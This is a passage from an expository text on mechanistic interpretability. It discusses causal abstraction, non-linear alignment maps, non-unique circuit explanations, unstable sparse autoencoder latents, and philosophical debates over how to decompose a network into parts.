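Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's steps have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined causal abstraction for causal models, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the version researchers use in practice.

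One of their examples is a task from Geiger and colleagues. The input has four items. The network has to say whether the answer to "Are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "Are the last two equal?" A natural algorithm works out both answers and then compares them. To test whether the network does this, a researcher

1. chooses a layer and rewrites its activations in new coordinates with a reversible function $\phi$, called the *alignment map* (Ben's change from $u$ and $v$ to $p$ and $q$ is a simple one);
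2. assigns a separate group of these coordinates to each intermediate step of the algorithm, perhaps leaving some unused;
3. runs the network on a base input and on a source input;
4. repeats the base run with one group of coordinates set to its values from the source run, converts the result back into ordinary activations with $\phi^{-1}$, and lets the network finish; and
5. makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs.

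The swap in step 4 is an *interchange intervention*. This is what the algorithm predicts for one of them:

| Run | Input | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source | D E F F | no | yes | no |
| Base, with "First two equal?" from the source | A A B C | no | no | yes |

The network's output should change to "yes", although it is "no" for both inputs. Ordinary patching often shows only that an item affects the output, whereas here the algorithm also specifies what the new output should be. The proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If they agree on every swap, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network in the usual sense. Stricter definitions also cover activations that no input would produce.

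Nobody knows in advance which coordinates hold the answer to "Are the first two equal?", so Geiger and colleagues train the alignment map $\phi$. They adjust it until the swaps produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible, then measure the accuracy on new swaps. They use only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

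### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
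4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The paper describes the conditions as reasonable, though not universal. It shows that an untrained transformer almost certainly meets the condition about different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The condition about reaching every output can fail in theory, because the final layer of some language models can't rank certain words first.

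The result holds, roughly, because a complicated enough map can fit any algorithm. Every input has its own activation, so the map can compute from that activation what the algorithm would have computed at any step. A swap then produces a new combination of coordinates, which the map must turn back into an activation. Some activation always leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can send the new combination there. This is like writing a codebook after reading both the coded text and the message you hope to find in it. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

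The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using a small three-layer network for the equality task. With linear maps, the natural algorithm fitted much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held the two answers. With non-linear maps, it fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy even on the untrained network. One algorithm, which copies the first item and does the rest in a single step, stayed at around 50 percent with every kind of map, about what random guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

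They also tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues studied. Their algorithm determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then gives the name that should come next. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted the smaller models too, and it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It fitted the two smallest models less well after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet with the most complex map, the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

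The theorem doesn't cover these fits because it applies only to networks that solve the task. An untrained model has random weights and can't choose the right name, so most of the computation that seemed to be in the model must be in the map.

This matters for parts that researchers define only by their role. Suppose an "ABBA detector" is whatever behaves, under some map, as that step of the algorithm requires. Then all of these models have one, including the untrained ones. We therefore learn nothing about how a model chooses the right name by finding that it has an ABBA detector in this sense, because even models that can't choose the right name have one. A role can pick out a part only if we also limit what could fill it.

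Linear maps provide such a limit. With a linear map, accuracy on the name task roughly followed the largest model's own performance, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear assumption attractive, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Accuracy with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

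*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that holds one of an algorithm's variables in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences seem to have such representations, so ruling them out would be unwise. Similarly, some neuroscientists consider linear mappings from brains to models too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive.

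The way networks compute is another reason for the limit. The next layer's weights read the activations by taking dot products, so they can pick up a linear coordinate directly. If a value is encoded in a more complicated way, the network has to decode it before using it. If no later part of the network does this, only the researcher has access to the value, and it fails 2′ because it doesn't help explain how the network produces its output. On this view, a map should be no more powerful than the part of the network that is supposed to read the result.

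Another check is to test a map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on a different set, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned about particular names instead of finding where the model represents their order.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Explanations can fail to be unique even without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. An algorithm can build this from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as

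- ($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$), or
- ($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$).

They first ran each possible circuit as if it were a complete network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Then they tried to label every neuron in these circuits with a logical operation. More than one label can fit the same neuron. Suppose its value is $a + b$, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "$a$ or $b$", and if we count only values above 1.5, it computes "$a$ and $b$". The behaviour of later neurons rules out some labels, but the circuits still had an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

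The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Networks that computed several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but increasing the number of operations beyond four made no clear difference. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

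These numbers probably overstate how much the explanations conflict. If a network has two redundant routes, each can be a perfect circuit, and both can be real, as a person's two kidneys are. Adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. Running a circuit by itself shows only what it can do alone, whereas the completeness test compares how the circuit and the whole model respond to damage. The neuron with the value $a+b$ carries enough information for both labels, and the disagreement is about where to draw a line. But the 159 matches passed a stricter test on the network's own activations, so we can't dismiss them in the same way.

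Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't single out one explanation. They also ask why anyone should reject a very different account just because it has one more node. They accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but think anyone who claims they don't needs to show why it would disappear.

### Latents that split, combine and change

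Some researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a *canonical* set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on two language models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If a latent improves the reconstruction of the model's activations, it contains information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined SAE is counting the same information twice. In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

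Larger SAEs also divide the same information differently. Earlier researchers had seen a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues found that latents can also combine. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination.

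The sparsity penalty can lead training to combine two features into one latent, even if the network always processes them separately. Suppose that blue is the direction $(1, 0)$ and square is $(0, 1)$, so a blue square gives the activation $(1, 1)$. Separate latents for blue and square would each have an activity of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" latent with the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ would have an activity of only about 1.41, and so a lower penalty.

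To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents. The new SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. For example, it broke a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only the labels of such pieces, a language model picked the correct original latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The experiment also didn't test whether the model the latents came from uses the Germany direction when it processes text about Einstein.

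A part can have parts of its own. A heart, for example, is made of cells and is still a component of the circulatory system. The Einstein latent is related to the "science" and "Germany" latents in a different way. They are all directions in the same layer, and the Einstein direction is roughly a weighted sum of the others. Dividing it therefore gives new coordinates at the same level, like Ben's $p$ and $q$, rather than a lower-level mechanism.

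Latents can also change when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared up to 96 such runs. Unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspace they spanned did, and its main directions in one run accurately approximated the corresponding subspaces in the others.

Suppose one run finds the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another finds $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. The runs have no direction in common, but each pair spans the same plane. That is unremarkable here because the plane is the whole activation space. The study's result is interesting because its subspaces had relatively few dimensions.

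Retraining an SAE doesn't change the model, so a latent that disappears between runs is a poor candidate for one of the model's parts, at least as an exact direction, and the subspace is a better one. Hu and colleagues cite a similar pattern for circuits, in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed.

### Cutting a neuron into quarters

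Philosophers of mechanism face a version of the same problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, considers why a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter at one end after neurotransmitter reaches the other. A textbook would describe receptors, ion channels, the spread of depolarisation and the entry of calcium. Franklin-Hall's alternative explanation divides the cell into quarters. The neurotransmitter changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases its own neurotransmitter.

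This account is a bad explanation, even though every step in it is true and causal and it describes organised parts. Franklin-Hall calls the mistake a *carving error* and argues that the mechanists' usual standards for parts don't rule it out.

- **Independent detection.** Scientists should be able to detect a part with several different devices. But an electron microscope detects density, and scientists decide where one part ends and another begins. They can measure the properties of a quarter-neuron in several ways too.
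- **Manipulation.** Changing a part should change something else, and changing a quarter-neuron does. Quarter-neurons also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability.
- **Existence in normal conditions.** A part shouldn't be something that appears only in a contrived experiment. Quarter-neurons exist in every healthy neuron.
- **Stability.** A part should have stable properties. If any stability is enough, quarter-neurons qualify. If a part must be as stable as possible, only the basic constituents of physics qualify, and proteins don't. Franklin-Hall also tries a rule in between, on which the relevant properties of a part must last wherever the behaviour of the whole does. A quarter-neuron's ability to pass on the signal meets that rule.

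One could also accept whatever parts scientists accept. Franklin-Hall compares this to saying that a species is any group that taxonomists recognise as a species, which does not explain what a species is.

Premise 2′ doesn't clearly exclude quarter-neurons either. A quarter-neuron is a length of membrane with channels in it, and the membrane and channels help to explain how it passes on a signal. But its boundaries are arbitrary, because the explanation would be just as good if we moved all the cuts along by a tenth of the neuron's length. We have much less freedom with a sodium channel, since a boundary that left out the charged helix would exclude the part that responds to voltage.

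A defender of the textbook account can also argue that it lets us answer more questions. We can use it to predict what happens if a drug blocks sodium channels, whereas the account with four chunks leaves those channels out. But an account of every atom would let us answer even more questions, so the defender has to explain why we shouldn't go into that much detail. Mechanists often recommend describing the components just one level below the phenomenon. Franklin-Hall objects that nobody can find the components one level down without first knowing which pieces are components.

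### Looking for the one true decomposition

According to Williams and colleagues, interpretability researchers often write as if each network had a single natural division into parts, regardless of what they want to explain. If such a division exists, the differences between SAEs' results are errors that a better method could remove.

None of the experiments rules out a single true decomposition. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend that people who want them try other methods. But anyone looking for the true decomposition has to answer Franklin-Hall's question about what would make it the true one.

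The complete list of a neural network's weights, neurons and operations is an exact and undisputed description of it. But like an atom-by-atom account of a nerve cell, which is too detailed to show how the cell passes on a signal, the list is hard to learn from. Researchers began looking for features and circuits because they wanted a coarser description. Once they leave out detail, they need a reason to think there is only one right way to do so. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they prefer a coherent account and dislike unresolved alternatives.

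### Accepting several decompositions

Williams and colleagues recommend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different aim. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches a unique real structure.

This accounts well for latents that split. Someone checking whether a text is about chemistry needs a broad latent, while someone trying to stop a model from discussing one chemical element needs a narrow one. Neither has to show that the other's latent is unreal. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

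Part of the argument for pluralism is that mechanisms nest, so a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity or explain it by ion channels. This doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, whose parts are at the same level, and it doesn't settle the conflict between the two ways of computing "exclusive or". Méloux and colleagues held the behaviour and the standard of explanation fixed, so differences in purpose can't account for the many explanations they found.

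Still, a pluralist can say that Ana and Ben don't contradict each other, because both correctly predict the effect of every change to the layer. They disagree only if Ana claims that the network uses $u$ and $v$ and not $p$ and $q$, or Ben claims the reverse. Neither should claim this without evidence from the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

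Pluralists can deny that quarter-neurons are equally good parts by saying that dividing neurons into quarters is useful for almost nothing. Franklin-Hall might reply that this just replaces what scientists approve of with what they find useful. But people can test whether a decomposition is useful for a stated purpose, and it can fail.

A more serious worry is that something can be useful without being part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change a model's output through a dormant route. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied partly by arguing that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't support a claim about how the model ordinarily works, because the model doesn't ordinarily use the route. Pluralists can accept both aims, but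 an explanation of ordinary behaviour still has to pass the tests for that aim.

### Adding constraints

The remaining response is to gather more evidence or add assumptions until fewer decompositions fit. Joshi and colleagues call the hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish an *equivalence class*. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, changing the layer and reading the output won't distinguish Ana's decomposition from Ben's, but examining the earlier units will.

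More varied data can also help. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the data contain the necessary variation, and if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them.

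**Simple maps.** Allowing only linear maps removes many of the spurious fits to untrained networks. Ana's and Ben's descriptions are both linear, so this restriction rules out neither. A division into four quarters is also very simple, so simplicity alone doesn't answer Franklin-Hall.

**Stability across runs.** Researchers have reason to distrust a latent that vanishes when they repeat the analysis. But a latent that reappears isn't necessarily a part, because an arbitrary decomposition, such as cutting every neuron into quarters, can also be repeated. Stability is more useful for deciding how much to claim. If the individual directions change between runs but their subspace persists, researchers can propose the subspace as a part and leave open which directions within it, if any, are parts. This claim is safer but less informative, since a subspace with many dimensions may have no short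 functional label.

Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, where the temperature evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms.

The best reply to Franklin-Hall is to require that a part's components interact more strongly with each other than with their surroundings, which isn't among the standards for parts that Franklin-Hall includes. This requirement excludes quarter-neurons, because the electrical signal crosses from one quarter to the next just as it travels within one. A sodium channel qualifies, because its atoms hold together much more strongly than the channel holds to its surroundings. Tightly bound systems can contain still more tightly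 bound ones, so the standard can leave more than one level to choose from, but it limits the candidates at each level. Researchers can then choose the level that suits their purpose.

It could also help with Ana and Ben. Suppose that the next layer computes

$$u' = 0.6u + 0.4v, \qquad v' = 0.4u + 0.6v.$$

Both of Ana's new numbers depend heavily on both of her old ones. For Ben, however,

$$p' = u' + v' = p, \qquad q' = u' - v' = 0.2q,$$

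so neither of his numbers affects the other. This favours $p$ and $q$, though only weakly, because many linear steps have *some* coordinates that stay separate. It would be much better evidence if the same two coordinates stayed separate through several layers, including the threshold functions between them.

Povich and Craver raised the possibility that a network has no parts with boundaries of their own above the level of its individual nodes. If a language model is like this for some task, researchers could still find directions that change its behaviour and name them for their effects. But those directions wouldn't be parts in this sense, and the mechanistic explanation would have to cite individual neurons and weights, or the organisation of the whole network.
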